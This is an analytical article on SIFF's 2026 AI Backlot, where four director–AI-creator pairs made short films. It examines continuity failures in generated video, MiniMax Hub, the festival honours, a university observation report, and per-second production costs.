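Lightcone wanted *我能* ("I Can") to look realistic. The film includes a group scene in a place called 妈妈之家 ("Mothers' Home"), with a table and several beds. Huang Lei did not know how well the tools would handle real human faces, and told Yicai that he and Wu Hankun ran into one problem after another as soon as they started.

They decided to return to ordinary filmmaking wherever they could. Actors performed the scenes in front of a camera, and AI then redrew the footage. Huang said this greatly improved the acting, and that complicated emotions no longer seemed to come from a machine.

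One common method of redrawing is to compress the real footage, add some noise, and have the model remove the noise guided by a new prompt. In the formula from the first section, x_t = (1 − t)·x + t·ε, x is the footage and t starts at perhaps 0.6 instead of 1. A low starting value preserves the actor's expressions but also most of the original picture, while a high value allows a completely different look but erases small movements around the eyes and mouth. Other systems extract the actor's pose or outlines to use as a guide, and they face a similar trade-off between keeping the performance and changing the image.

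Wu, who is an actor, thought that AI tends to smooth away the flaws that make a performance believable. People itch, hurt, get thirsty and react unpredictably, whereas a model produces something close to the average. Redrawing is a reasonable answer because the footage already contains the odd hesitation, but Cover News reports that the picture lost resolution and that acting styles did not match from shot to shot. The film combined redrawn footage with fully generated material, and viewers could probably sense the difference when one followed the other.

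Wu estimated that AI quickly produces work worth 70 points out of 100, but that getting from 70 to 90 is very hard. That improvement can take many generations and corrections to individual frames. Chinese creators call repeated generation "drawing cards", after games in which players pay for a random card and hope for a rare one. Huang found this way of working difficult at first, because a director normally expects to decide everything. When the software failed to carry out an instruction, he learned to stop insisting on it and generate more versions to choose from.

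Huang also preferred to start from words rather than reference images. A picture contains everything that was in front of the lens, so the model may reproduce something the director never meant to include, such as the furniture in a photograph chosen for its light. Wang solved a related problem by removing everything except the lines. Huang used a proper script and described what he wanted.

Yicai reports that Lightcone hired a professional composer and that, according to Huang, people did the final mix entirely by hand, without AI. Huang said AI could not place sounds on the right frame, as a film requires. Shanghai Observer reports that the composer tried working with AI assistance, and that the team recorded some of the dialogue with actors and generated the rest. The accounts differ slightly, but both may be right, because the final mix comes after the music and dialogue are made.

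#### The table and the beds

The group scene at Mothers' Home produced the clearest failure of the four projects. The table lay across the room when an actor stood in front of it, but lengthwise when the actor stood at its side. The number of beds also changed, and Huang could see three from an angle that should have shown only two. The software did not recognize these changes as errors. Huang pointed out that every props assistant knows a vase on the left of a table must stay on the left.

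On a real set, the room itself keeps the pictures consistent. A camera turns each point in the room into a point in the picture according to

x = f·X/Z and y = f·Y/Z

where X and Y are the point's distances to the side and above the camera's line of sight, Z is its distance in front of the camera, and f depends on the lens. When the crew moves the camera, X, Y and Z change for the table, the beds and the actor together. The table may look quite different from the side, but it has not moved.

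Furniture can move between generated shots because there is no physical room to keep it in place. "An actor in front of a table" and "an actor beside a table" correspond to different groups of training images, and the table's usual position differs between them. Either shot can be convincing on its own. The number of beds can change for the same reason, since a prompt for a shared bedroom fits two beds as well as three.

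According to China.com.cn's summary, the observers' explanation is that a real camera works within three-dimensional space, while a model learns about space from the statistics of two-dimensional images. They call the result an image without an anchor. Geometry supports part of this. Perspective projection divides by the distance Z, so a small table nearby and a large one further away can produce the same picture, and a single image could come from many different rooms.

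But flat training images cannot be the whole explanation, because video models also learn from moving shots, which contain information about depth because near objects shift faster than distant ones. This is one reason a table often stays in place within a clip. Huang's problem arose between separate clips that showed different views of the same room, and the short shots that models learn from seldom return to a room from the other side. More video would help less than a lasting record of the room that every clip could use.

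A team can make such a record by hand by building a rough 3D model of the room, placing the camera in it for each shot and using the resulting picture as a guide, much as Wang used his line art. This brings back some of the work that AI was supposed to remove. Filming the actors in a complete set would also keep the furniture consistent, but the team would need a set. Redrawing an actor's performance does not help with furniture that the camera never recorded.

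Huang thought that computing power was part of the problem too. He said that realism needed vastly more of it than an animated style, and that one high-quality realistic frame might occupy several large racks of machines for twenty hours. This resembles the computing needs of conventional rendering, in which software calculates the path of light through a detailed 3D scene. A diffusion model does roughly the same amount of calculation for a cartoon as for a realistic clip of the same size and length, if the number of steps is the same. Realism is more demanding mainly because viewers know what a face or a bedroom should look like, so the team has to throw away more attempts. Huang's comments to Yicai about wide shots are more plausible. He said that those with several real performers usually came out badly, and that he would like an option to use more computing power on a single difficult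 shot. In a wide shot, each face takes up only a small part of the picture, and the model has to keep more people and objects consistent.

### Bicycle Kids: a photograph, some memories and a surprise

Hou Zuxin and Mark Wachholz worked between Beijing and Berlin on *活下来的碎片* ("Fragments That Survived"). Hou, who had made documentaries, told a festival audience that Wachholz generated one of their images from an old photograph she had and her description of her memories of Beijing's hutongs, the narrow lanes of the old city. The picture gave her goosebumps, Shanghai Observer reports. The newspaper doesn't say what was in the picture or whether it appears in the film, and the plot has received little attention.

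In the anecdote, the pair divided the work so that Hou supplied a place she knew and Wachholz looked for a way to present it. Anyone can see roughly whether a picture matches most prompts, but a description of a childhood street leaves out so much that thousands of different pictures would fit it. Only Hou could judge whether the result resembled what she remembered, so the pair needed her reaction more than a technically better image.

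An old photograph records what was in front of the camera, including things that nobody thought important. A model that extends the photograph adds walls, doors and bicycles that are typical of such streets but may never have been in that one, which is a problem for a documentary maker. Hou's goosebumps are good evidence that the picture moved her, but not that it was accurate. Vivid pictures can also alter a memory, so after a few weeks it may be hard to say which details came from the lane and which from the software. In a film about how memory feels, this may be acceptable or even intended.

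Wachholz was more comfortable with unplanned results than the other creators were. He said that AI does not have to be a tool under complete control, and can be a creative partner who brings something the director did not expect, as a cinematographer or composer does. The comparison fits the hutong picture, which Hou could not have drawn or specified in advance. It fits less well when a director wants to build on an unexpected result, because a cinematographer can explain the idea and repeat it from another angle, while a model's next unexpected result may be inconsistent with the first.

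An unexpected picture does little harm while a pair is still looking for an image, and it can suggest a better film, as Li Zheyan's absurd plot suggestions did for Tri-Head. Once thirty finished shots show the same room, though, an unexpected table is a continuity error. Bicycle Kids may have had an advantage here if their film's title describes its form as well as its subject, because separate fragments of memory don't have to match as closely as the shots of a continuous scene.

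## The premiere, the workshops and the one-day challenge, 14 and 15 June 2026

On 13 June, a month after production began, the AI creators walked the festival's red carpet. Over the next two days, the four pairs worked in front of visitors on the fourth floor of the Shanghai Film Art Center, a cinema complex. The festival's programme notice, Shanghai Observer's *第28届上海国际电影节“AI片场”活动日程发布* (2026) ("Schedule released for AI Backlot"), opens with the slogan that AI is entering the film set but creators are still the leading characters.

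### Filmmaking in public

Xu and Deng describe a darkened room with red and blue neon, where each pair sat at a long table and stared at their screens. The pairs worked on a rectangular platform, which Cover News compared to a fighting ring. Banners above it carried invitations such as "Ask on the spot" and "Come up and try". Shanghai Observer reported that when there was no room left, the creators sat on the floor with their laptops and kept talking.

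Large screens at the corners showed the work live. Visitors could open a pair's files to see the prompts, assets, discarded shots and credits each shot had used. Jiefang Daily reports that one eight-second shot by N.I. had used more than 2,000 credits, which surprised people. Visitors asked how to write a prompt and whether AI would put producers out of work, according to Yicai.

Anyone could look up how many attempts a good shot had taken, or ask the person who had made it. Two days in a crowded room were enough for such spot checks, but hardly enough to go through a month of files.

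Reports disagree about the size of the room and, more seriously, about how many people came:

| Source | Floor area | Attendance |
|---|---|---|
| Jiefang Daily | 800 to 900 m² | more than 500 in the first half-day |
| Shanghai Observer | under 800 m² | nearly 1,000 over two days |
| Yicai | 800 m² | no figure |
| MiniMax | no figure | nearly 2,000 "industry guests" |

The difference in area is trivial and may only depend on whether the measurement included a corridor. The attendance figures are harder to reconcile. Tong Ying of the festival centre gave the figure of 500, and four half-days at that rate would give MiniMax's 2,000, but only if the rate never fell and nobody came twice. Shanghai Observer's lower figure is probably safer, because the paper covered the event very favourably and had no reason to understate the crowd. Even 2,000 people would be less than half a per cent of the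 festival's admissions in 2025.

### The premiere and its two honours

The four films premiered on the evening of 14 June in a ballroom at the Crowne Plaza hotel, where the festival also presented the observation report, according to PR Newswire. Shanghai Observer describes a long queue and quotes a journalist who said it had been too long since they had seen one at a film industry event.

N.I. received the Visual Exploration Honour for *愿力司*, and Bicycle Kids received the Industry Exploration Honour for *活下来的碎片*. Lightcone and Tri-Head received nothing.

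The two honours fit awkwardly with Shanghai Observer's description of the unit as having no competition or scoring jury. The organisers could reply that both titles reward exploration and neither ranks the films. But an audience can still see which two of the four teams the organisers wanted to single out. A visual honour is also a judgement on finished pictures, and Huang Jianxin had argued that it was too early to look only at those.

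Jiefang Daily does not name the people who chose the winners or give their criteria. This matters especially for N.I., because the academic observers came from Li Xinxin's own university school and may have had a vote. The industry honour is more puzzling, because MiniMax calls the Bicycle Kids film "a poetic visual essay on the philosophy of life", which does not sound like an obvious commercial model. Perhaps the organisers were thinking of how the pair worked between Beijing and Berlin. Without stated criteria, the honours are better read as encouragement than as evidence that these were the two best films.

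The doctoral student who had wanted Shanghai to embrace AI also asked Jiefang Daily whether SIFF might become the first festival to create a real award for AI films. Beijing has had a competitive AIGC unit since 2024, so SIFF would not be the first.

### MiniMax Hub

During the two days, MiniMax officially launched Hub, which the teams had used for much of their work. The company had noticed that creators spent a lot of time moving material between separate tools for pictures, video, sound and editing. Hub puts an AI agent, a language model that can operate other software, between the user and those tools. A user might supply a page of script and a folder of character pictures and ask for a 30-second scene. The agent splits the job into tasks. According to MiniMax's product page, separate agents for text, images, video and audio then work on the tasks at the same time. Hub merges the results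 for the user to edit and export.

Hub is a desktop program, so it can work directly with files on the user's computer. Users can save a procedure as a "Skill" and run it again. N.I. built Skills to prepare images in batches, and used Hub to research visual styles and edit footage.

Running agents in parallel saves time only when their tasks don't depend on one another. Agents can make a voice-over and a title card at the same time, but a clip of the Jade Maiden has to wait until her reference picture is right. Hub also doesn't change the underlying video model, so even if an agent fetches the correct picture of a room every time, the model may still turn the table around.

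Hub did not replace the teams' other software either. On 15 June, Jiefang Daily's reporters watched Lightcone try one synthetic voice after another in Jianying, a popular editing app owned by MiniMax's competitor ByteDance. MiniMax had helped to set up the platform where this took place, and was presenting Hub at the event as a single workspace for everything.

The four teams had already used the program for a month before its launch. MiniMax offers it as a free download and also uses the name MiniMax Design for it on the product page.

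The experiment's main tool was therefore a product the sponsor was about to launch, but the teams still spoke openly about what went wrong. The lack of a comparable film made mainly with another company's tools is a more lasting difficulty, because it makes the limits of MiniMax's software in June 2026 hard to separate from the limits of AI video in general.

### My Story: a film in six hours

On 15 June the pairs took part in "My Story", a live challenge with topics set by Yi Zhongtian, a historian famous in China for his television lectures. They received the topics that day and had about six hours to make a film. At 14:30 the presenter cleared visitors from the platform so that the pairs could concentrate. At 16:00 the presenter announced that 15 minutes remained, so the pairs must have started at around ten. N.I. handed in its film first. When only one pair was left, the spectators gathered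 round and applauded to encourage them.

N.I. drew the topic of a film fan. SIFF's 2026 commemorative ticket stubs were jigsaw puzzle pieces, and Wang Ze and Li used one as the starting point for a story about a person who loves cinema from childhood to old age. The 103-second film imitates live action and includes a martial-arts fight. Some shots are based on photographs, including pictures of Shanghai's Grand Theatre, an old cinema, which Wang processed before giving them to the model.

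CGTN's *Inside SIFF's AI Backlot* (2026) describes the task slightly differently, as a one-minute film made only from AI-generated content. Either the rules were flexible or CGTN simplified them.

The pair spent about three and a half minutes on each second of film, including the time to think of a story. The animation alone for *愿力司* had taken one or two weeks. Even one week, at eight hours a day, would come to eight minutes per second of film, not counting the script.

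Li thought the faster film was the weaker one. She told Jiefang Daily that the acting and the photographic quality of the shots fell short of what she had imagined. After a month of working in ink wash, she and Wang had chosen a style in which viewers notice small errors. The story did help in one respect, because people expect a face to change over a lifetime. A difference between two clips that would count as drift in another film can therefore pass for ageing.

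Lightcone, which had spent the month struggling with human faces, made a film about two talking fish. The title, *子非鱼* ("You Are Not a Fish"), comes from an exchange in the *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist classic, about whether a man can know that fish are happy. Huang Jianxin also told Yicai that the Beijing–Berlin team had started from Zhuangzi's dream of being a butterfly and found an unexpected angle. He may have meant the film that Bicycle Kids made for the challenge rather than its longer film.

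The event was good evidence that small teams can make AI shorts quickly. Spectators watched pairs of people receive a topic they had not seen before and finish a short in a working day, which makes a hidden crew or weeks of preparation unlikely. Wang estimated that N.I. spent a little over a thousand yuan in credits on its film. But these were selected creators who had just practised together for a month and were using procedures they had already tested. A beginner would have needed much longer. An ordinary subscriber might also have waited longer for each clip, since MiniMax had a strong reason to keep its servers responsive that afternoon.

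A film of under two minutes also avoids the hardest problem the pairs had met, keeping people and rooms stable through a long scene. Because each team had its own topic and style, the four results don't show which way of working was best. Jiefang Daily calls the event a contest, and an opinion piece by CGTN editor Gong Zhe (2026) describes Yi as one of the judges, but neither names a winner.

In December 2025 the film festival on Hainan island had already hosted a 72-hour AI filmmaking contest with 105 teams, ten of which the organisers shortlisted (China Daily, 2025). Shanghai's event was smaller and gave far fewer examples of what people could do under time pressure, but it let visitors see how they did it. Tong had presented AI Backlot as different from both award contests and hackathons, though by the end of its second day it had included a mild version of each.

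Yi doubted that AI could take over the essential part of the work. He told Cover News that it gives everyone the same technical means but cannot give them the same taste. According to Gong Zhe, he also asked whether AI can itch, because he considered an itch a subtle and uniquely human experience. Even a perfect film would not show whether an AI system feels anything. The acting that disappointed Li raises a more practical version of the same concern, since the audience only needs the character to look itchy.

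### The workshops

The festival ran workshops in a hall next door throughout both days. All four pairs spoke about their month of work, alongside producers, technology companies and a law firm that advised on copyright and contracts.

#### Image-making

Tri-Head's session was about how many people it takes to generate a picture. Yu Xi pointed out that a single picture contains decisions from many departments, and expected an AI creator to know enough to coordinate the different skills, but not to be an expert in all of them.

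At the same session, Yu Baimei, one of the supervisors, warned film companies not to confuse AI with cinema for the next two years. He said models still made mistakes with gravity, props and the way one action leads to another. He told Yicai that the solution would have to come from world models, AI systems that learn how a physical environment behaves, including the effects of gravity, wind and air resistance.

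Yu Baimei gave two tests for when AI would be ready. He told Yicai that it would have a chance in cinemas once nobody could distinguish it from filmed footage. Cover News quotes him as saying that it belongs in film when it really helps, and that coming close to film is not enough. Some AI footage already met the second test, because it was useful even if everyone could tell it was made with AI. The producer Ren Ning said that many young filmmakers now attach a homemade AI sample to their scripts to show producers what kind of film they have in mind.

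At Lightcone's workshop on realism, Ren predicted that within a year or two audiences might see films in cinemas that made deep use of AIGC. Gong Zhe's article describes Bona's *Sanxingdui: Future Past* as China's first AI-assisted feature to get a theatrical release, which suggests that this had partly happened.

#### Animation

The second workshop was titled "Can everyone make animation now?" Wang, Li and Zhang Chiyu agreed that AI had simplified much of the traditional 3D process, including fitting characters with the digital skeletons that animators move. But creators now needed to write good prompts, turn their visual taste into instructions and understand roughly how the software works. Shanghai Observer concludes that the difficulty had shifted from manual work to thinking.

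The pair's experience only partly supports this. Wang had directed an animation without being able to draw, but Li still wanted a concept artist for professional work.

#### Cross-cultural work

Hou Zuxin and Mark Wachholz spoke mostly about the relationship between the two partners and the software, with the hutong picture as an example.

Gong Zhe reports that Wachholz also told reporters that "film is film" and that there was no need to distinguish films made with AI. This is nearly the opposite of Yu Baimei's advice. Huang Jianxin suggested to Sixth Tone that AI cinema might become a genre with its own aesthetic. He thought AI was already better than live action at showing legends, myths and the supernatural.

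N.I.'s two films give his view some support. The pair won an honour for a story set in heaven, and Li was dissatisfied with their realistic one about a person going to the cinema. But they had a month to make the first and six hours to make the second, so time may explain the difference as much as subject does.

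## What the university observers reported, June 2026

In *AI影像融合创制行业观察报告* (roughly "Industry observation report on combined AI filmmaking"), the organisers tried to draw lasting lessons from the four productions. Its main conclusion is that people remain at the centre of filmmaking even when AI generates the pictures. The observers support this with specific and often unflattering details, but four short films are too little evidence for some of their broader claims.

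### Authors, method and release

The School of Theater, Film and Television at the Communication University of China compiled the report. According to IT时代网, the organisers wanted AI Backlot to produce more than talk and events, so they invited the school to observe, record and study the whole project.

The observers followed the teams for a month and interviewed them. They could also draw on the records that the festival required, which Jiefang Daily says included the lessons each team drew afterwards. Much of this material is the creators' own account. N.I. worked online between Beijing and Suzhou, and Bicycle Kids between Beijing and Berlin, so nobody could watch either team work in one place, as an observer on a film set can. Wang Ze planned his shots in his head, so observers could learn about his planning only by asking him, and people usually remember their reasons for a choice as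 tidier than they were.

Cover News writes that the pairs worked with the "support" of the supervisors and the academic observers. The word may only be polite, but if the observers commented on early versions, they influenced the process they were studying.

It is unclear how many interviews the school held or how it chose its quotations. By comparison, *The New Threshold of Creative Labor*, a study by Sönmez and Gülay, is based on interviews with eight film professionals in Türkiye, the same number of people as in the four Shanghai teams. The researchers say they used reflexive thematic analysis, a method in which researchers label passages in the transcripts, group the labels into themes and treat the result as their own interpretation. Their sample is no more representative than the Shanghai teams, but readers can see how they got from the interviews to their conclusions.

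PR Newswire says the report debuted with the films on 14 June, while IT时代网 and China.com.cn say the school formally published it on 19 June. The report was probably presented at the premiere and published five days later. That would have given the observers some time to take in the finished films, but not enough for much new research.

The disagreement about the teams' files matters more. China.com.cn reports that the school released all the project files and working materials with the report, while IT时代网 says it released some of them. "Some" is more credible, because IT时代网's summary is written on the organisers' behalf, and they had no reason to understate their own openness. China.com.cn's article appeared two days later with the same order of topics and many of the same quotations, so "all" may just be careless rewording. Because the two summaries are so similar, they don't independently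 confirm each other, and most of what outsiders can learn about the report comes from them.

Only a complete set of files would settle N.I.'s shooting ratio, because whoever chose a partial set may have left out the worst or dullest failures. Even complete files might not let anyone remake the films exactly, because that would require the same random noise and the same version of the model, and companies often replace their models.

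The press release calls the document the "world's first Industry Observation Report on AI-Film Hybrid Creation". This is a promotional claim about a narrow category that probably has few entries. Researchers had already studied AI filmmaking, for instance in the 2025 survey *Generative AI for Film Creation*. But the school had unusual access, since it could follow whole productions from the start instead of interviewing people long after they had finished their films.

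### Who is responsible for the film

The observers first address the fear that AI will replace writers and directors. They accept that it can do research, outline a plot, write character biographies and turn spoken ideas into a readable draft. It can also generate several versions of a shot with different simulated lenses and lighting. In their view, AI changes how writers and directors work but leaves them responsible for the result. The writer still has to build the characters and rewrite the text, and the director still has to decide the film's purpose, keep its style consistent and choose among the versions.

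Their main example is the argument within N.I. about Azhi, the mother who prays for her daughter's death. A language model could have written either the harsher story or the gentler one, but Li Xinxin and Wang had to decide which one they wanted to show an audience.

This is good evidence that people made the important choices in *愿力司*. IT时代网's heading makes the stronger claim that writers and directors cannot hand over their responsibility. That is an ethical claim, which watching film teams can't establish. Most people would still hold a director responsible for a film even if software chose every shot.

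The project's design also made the finding likely. The festival chose human pairs, asked them for "true feelings" and told them to write down their decisions. No team tried to make as few decisions as possible. China.com.cn's version of the finding was that writers and directors now have more responsibility, but testing that would require a comparison with the same people's earlier films.

Huang Lei of Lightcone told Cover News that he often had to accept AI "as a creator" and go along with its logic. He remained responsible for the film but gave up part of his control over it. The observers described the director as the person who makes the final decision. That only partly fits Huang, who picked the clips but had to choose from those the software made available.

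### The "AI director"

The observers also see a new job emerging, the "AI director", because generating footage is becoming more complicated and somebody has to coordinate it. They compare this person to a cinematographer or an art director, who runs one part of a production and answers to the film's director.

Li Zheyan of Tri-Head said in IT时代网 that new models will soon replace creators who know only tools and techniques. The valuable creators, according to Li, understand what a work is meant to do and can tell whether a generated shot serves its characters, story and style.

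The four teams are weak evidence for a new profession, because the festival created the role by putting one AI creator in each pair. Even then, the roles overlapped in N.I., where Li Xinxin, the AI creator, wrote the final version of the script and Wang, the director, specified apertures in the prompts. A team of two also has no department to run.

The title "AI director" was already in use, in a different sense. Cover News lists AI directors among the occupations of the 22 finalists, and Jiefang Daily calls Mark Wachholz one, apparently meaning someone who directs films using AI. That person is in charge of the whole film, whereas the observers' AI director is in charge of one part of it. Credits and job advertisements from larger productions would show whether companies are hiring for the role the observers describe.

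### Scripts, prompts and written language

Yu Xi's view that a prompt is not a new kind of script became one of the report's general claims. The observers call the prompt an "intermediate text" that turns the people, situations and moods in a script into visual and sound instructions a model can use.

This is partly a matter of definition, but it has practical consequences. A team that loses its prompts can write new ones from the script, but it may not be able to reconstruct a lost script from its prompts. If agents such as the one in MiniMax Hub write more of the prompts, prompts will look even less like literature.

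The observers cannot say how a film without a script would have turned out, because there is no sign that any team tried to make one. A script might matter less for a poetic film made of fragments than for a story with a plot.

The observers also write of a "linguistic turn" (a phrase from twentieth-century philosophy), arguing that precise, expressive writing has become central to how people work with AI. Their evidence comes from Huang Lei of Lightcone, who preferred descriptions to reference pictures and told them that words are the most powerful and efficient tool people have.

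The teams' methods don't support a general preference for words. Wang relied on line drawings for his hardest scene, Tri-Head on picture assets, and Lightcone itself on filmed actors. Words seem to work best for the story and the purpose of a shot, and pictures for faces and positions. Researchers could test this by asking several creators to reproduce the same twenty shots, some with words alone and some with words and reference pictures, and counting the errors.

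Yu Baimei, one of the supervisors, advised against precise writing. He told Jiefang Daily's reporters to speak to AI instead of typing, saying that loose, ambiguous speech helps it connect distant subjects. He compared AI to a huge library that can cross five areas of knowledge in an instant. Yu was still recommending a way of using language, but for getting ideas, whereas Huang needed a particular room with a particular table in it. This difference suggests that the best kind of language depends on the task.

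The observers conclude that, as pictures become easier to make, a creator's literary education and own understanding of the world become the scarce part of art. Yu Xi and Wu Hankun both told them that AI tends towards the average. Qiu Sheng, a director who spoke at another of the festival's events, made a similar point in Xu and Deng's article. Qiu said that AI knows a sad person should cry, but a filmmaker can ask whether this person might not. Agreement from someone outside the project adds some support, but all three were describing a tendency, and Li Zheyan got some very strange suggestions from a language model just by asking for them.

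### When the important decisions happen

Sun Bin, the school's deputy dean, told Jiefang Daily that AI had sped up part of the work without making it simple, and that people had to make many professional judgements earlier and closer together.

Tri-Head, which settled so much in its assets before generating any video, is the clearest case.

The general claim that judgement moves earlier is too simple, because N.I. moved some decisions later, from the storyboard to the editing timeline. The observers describe this as a change from planning in advance to adjusting along the way.

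Both changes make sense if the deciding factor is how hard it is to change a decision later. A new face means new assets and new clips for every scene with that character, so it helps to settle the face early. A new camera angle may require only one new clip, so the team can leave it until the editor sees a problem. On a film set it is often the other way round. Filming a missing angle after the crew has packed up can be very expensive, while colour can wait until after the edit.

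The observers add that this freedom demands more discipline. Wang and Li could keep generating for as long as they had credits and time. On a set, a director sometimes has to stop because night falls or the actors' working day ends.

### Advisers and film schools

Small teams can get trapped in what the observers call an internal loop. They keep revising in response to the model's output and lose sight of the audience and the delivery date. Experienced advisers can break the loop by telling a team when a shot is good enough and which parts of a story to leave to AI. They can also warn about the limits of a subject, which in China presumably include what the censors will accept.

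The observers argue that AI has made this advice more important, because a generated image can look finished and still be wrong. One inaccurate prop can spoil a historical setting, and a room that is too perfect can make the characters in a realistic drama hard to believe. They say a badly generated shot, unlike a mediocre one filmed on set, can convey a meaning its makers never intended.

The evidence here is the three similar faces in Tri-Head's underwater scene. The incident shows that outsiders can notice a fault a team has stopped seeing, but not that the outsiders must be famous directors. A few friends who hadn't seen the film might have found the same problem in a minute. Because all four pairs had the same supervisors, nobody can tell how much worse the films would have been without them. The contrast with live action is also overstated, since a badly framed or cut live-action shot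 can mislead viewers too.

The observers want film schools to keep their specialisms but teach students enough about other crafts to work with them. They describe such a graduate as a "rooted" judge with a range of skills, rather than a rootless all-rounder. Their examples are Tri-Head and N.I., whose partners understood or shared each other's work.

This is sensible advice, and the pairs illustrate it well. But the observers studied people who already had these skills and did not compare ways of teaching them. They also saw no teams of narrow specialists, who might have done just as well with more time to explain things.

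Outside opinion is mixed. Hou Guangming (2026), writing in China Film News, argues that many young creators can operate the tools but lack the basics of film language and realistic storytelling. He says they cannot tell which emotional scenes need real actors and which supporting scenes they can leave to AI. He therefore wants film schools to do more than add optional courses on AI tools. He cites feedback from juries of AIGC competitions, who must have seen far more films than the four in Shanghai, but gives no figures.

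Employers may not share this view. The headline of Guancha's report on the festival's technology forum, *AI影视公司，不敢招影视专业学生* (2026) ("AI film companies don't dare to hire film students"), comes from a remark made there. A single remark is not hiring data, but if it is even partly true, film schools, including the one that wrote the observation report, have a strong interest in showing that AI productions lack the judgement their graduates have.

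### How far four teams can support a general claim

One example is enough to support some of the report's findings. Lightcone's table turned round between shots, so a good video model could still make that mistake in the spring of 2026. Li and Wang showed that a seven-minute animation can be finished without drawing a storyboard. Close observation of a few teams works well for such findings, and often better than a questionnaire, because the observers can find out how something happened.

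Four teams are enough to reveal common problems. If a problem affects half of all teams, the chance that at least one of four will run into it is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. If it affects one team in ten, the chance falls to 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. The report is therefore a useful but probably incomplete list of difficulties to expect.

The observations cover only four teams, so they are a poor guide to how common any practice is. Even if the four were a random sample of small AI film teams and all worked in the same way, the true share of teams working that way could be as low as 47%. At that share, four out of four would still occur by chance about one time in twenty (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The teams were not a random sample, since the festival picked the eight participants from nearly 500 applicants, and most of the claims rest on only one or two teams.

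None of the main examples above come from Bicycle Kids. This is a pity, because Wachholz's idea of AI as a creative partner fits the observers' conclusion less well than anything the other teams told them.

N.I., on the other hand, provides evidence on the script, the teamwork, the Disney-like faces and the missing storyboard. The observers may have found this pair the most interesting, as many journalists did. But Li Xinxin was a student at their school, and it would have been awkward for them to conclude that she had worked badly.

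Claims about causes are even harder to support, because AI Backlot had no comparison teams. He Jiashan of MiniMax told Xu and Deng that long scenes, consistency between shots and sharpness were the main weaknesses of most video models, which is weak evidence that the problems were not specific to MiniMax's tools. She had a reason to say that other companies' models shared these weaknesses, but no reason to invent the weaknesses themselves, so the teams' difficulties were probably not due only to inexperience.

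The observers also don't appear to have tested the films on an audience. They write about what viewers would understand, but the viewers in their examples are supervisors with decades of experience in film. Showing the underwater scene to thirty strangers and asking them who was who would have been inexpensive, and Tri-Head would have learned more from it than from another professional's opinion.

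The organisers had also announced the main conclusion before the school published it. The programme notice for the public days described creators as the leading characters, and at the premiere Tong Ying said that digital technology empowers human creativity and does not replace it. The same message appeared in the headlines of both summaries and of *“AI片场”观察* (2026) ("Observing AI Backlot"), an article in The Paper on 5 July. In November, a forum at the Chinese National Academy of Arts was still discussing whether judgement is the most precious thing in the age of AI, as Beijing Daily reported in *AI时代最珍贵的是判断力？* (2026). The conclusion may well be right, but many people in film believed it without the study, and repeating it does not add evidence for it.

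The observers' technical findings are more informative, because the sponsor probably wouldn't have chosen to advertise them, but they will also go out of date sooner. Huang Jianxin told the technology forum that changes everyone had expected to take five years had happened in one. Yu Baimei advised in Cover News that every judgement about AI should carry a date, because the technology changes so quickly.

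## Cost, time saved and picture quality

Most of the prices from AI Backlot come from one person, Wang Ze of N.I., and they are inconsistent. They still give a rough idea of what a short AI film cost in June 2026, if the reader knows which expenses they cover.

### What a credit was worth

Wang told Xu and Deng that *愿力司* had used about 200,000 credits, worth roughly 20,000 yuan (US$2,900). That is about 0.10 yuan a credit, and about 48 yuan a second for a seven-minute film. He told Jiefang Daily that the 103-second film from the six-hour challenge cost a little over 1,000 yuan in total, which works out to about 10 yuan a second.

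He also said that the eight-second shot that had surprised visitors by using more than 2,000 credits cost 几十元 ("some tens of yuan"), which can mean anything from 20 to 99 yuan. Even at 99 yuan, a credit would be worth less than 0.05 yuan, under half the 0.10-yuan value he gave Xu and Deng.

Discounts may explain the difference. Wyse's *Hailuo AI pricing, features, company info, and alternatives* lists 1,000 credits a month for $14.99 in April 2026, which is about 0.10 yuan each at seven yuan to the dollar. Atlas Cloud's *How Much Does Hailuo AI Cost* lists a promotional price of $27.99 for 4,500 credits, or just over 0.04 yuan each. Wang may have been thinking of the ordinary price on one occasion and a discounted one on the other. But neither page comes from MiniMax, and Chinese users of Hub may have paid a different price. MiniMax supplied N.I.'s credits, so Wang probably had no bill to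 check.

Because of this, credits are a better basis than yuan for comparing the two films. *愿力司* used about 480 credits per finished second. If Wang priced the whole film made in six hours at the same rate as the eight-second shot, its 1,000 yuan bought at least 20,000 credits, or about 200 per second. On that assumption, *愿力司* used at most two and a half times as many credits per second, although its price per second in yuan was five times as high. The shot that surprised the visitors used about 250 credits per second, fewer than the average for *愿力司*.

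The longer film used more, which makes sense because Li Xinxin and Wang had time for dozens of style tests. The Paper reports that one central shot, in which the Jade Maiden collects a prayer slip, went through 25 versions. On 15 June the deadline limited how often they could try again.

Atlas Cloud estimates that 1,000 credits buy 12 to 20 high-definition clips, so 200,000 credits would buy 2,400 to 4,000. If each clip lasted six seconds, N.I. would have generated more than 30 times the length of its film, at least twice the top of the traditional range of shooting ratios. This calculation is very rough, because it relies on an estimate from a company that sells access to a rival model and ignores the credits that must have gone on still pictures. Even so, N.I. appears to have discarded a great deal of what it generated.

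### Other AI films

Costs outside the festival vary even more. In December 2025, Xinmin Weekly interviewed Wu Xiyuan, a graphic designer who had made *汇龙奇潭*, a film of just over seven minutes, in about 20 evenings after work. The film cost him 2,000 yuan, a tenth of Wang's figure for one of similar length, and won a 100,000-yuan prize.

Huang Jianxin, who initiated the unit, had asked about prices at companies in Xiamen that make AI micro-dramas. According to Guancha, he told the festival's technology forum that a minute cost 500 yuan to make there, while companies in Beijing quoted 800 yuan.

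*Hell Grind*, at the other extreme, is a 95-minute fantasy action film by Higgsfield, an AI video company in San Francisco. TMTPost's *AI大厂开抢电影节编制* (2026) ("AI giants scramble for a place at film festivals") reports that 15 people made it in 14 days for less than $500,000, including $400,000 for computing.

| Production | Reported cost | Yuan per second | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
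| *汇龙奇潭* | 2,000 yuan | under 5 | the maker's expenses |
| N.I.'s six-hour film | over 1,000 yuan | about 10 | credits |
| AI micro-dramas | 500 to 800 yuan a minute | 8 to 13 | production cost or quoted price |
| *愿力司* | about 20,000 yuan | about 48 | credits |
| *Hell Grind* | under $500,000 | up to about 610 | whole production |

The most expensive film in the table cost more than a hundred times as much per second as the cheapest, so it makes no sense to quote a single price for AI film. The makers used different models and chose how many versions to generate and how many faults to accept. *愿力司* was expensive by the standards of AI micro-dramas, even though Wang's figure excludes wages and the micro-drama prices presumably include some.

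### What the comparisons leave out

Two people worked on *愿力司* for a month. If each had charged 10,000 yuan, their labour would have cost as much as the credits at Wang's higher rate. The budget omits their labour, the supervisors' advice and the computers.

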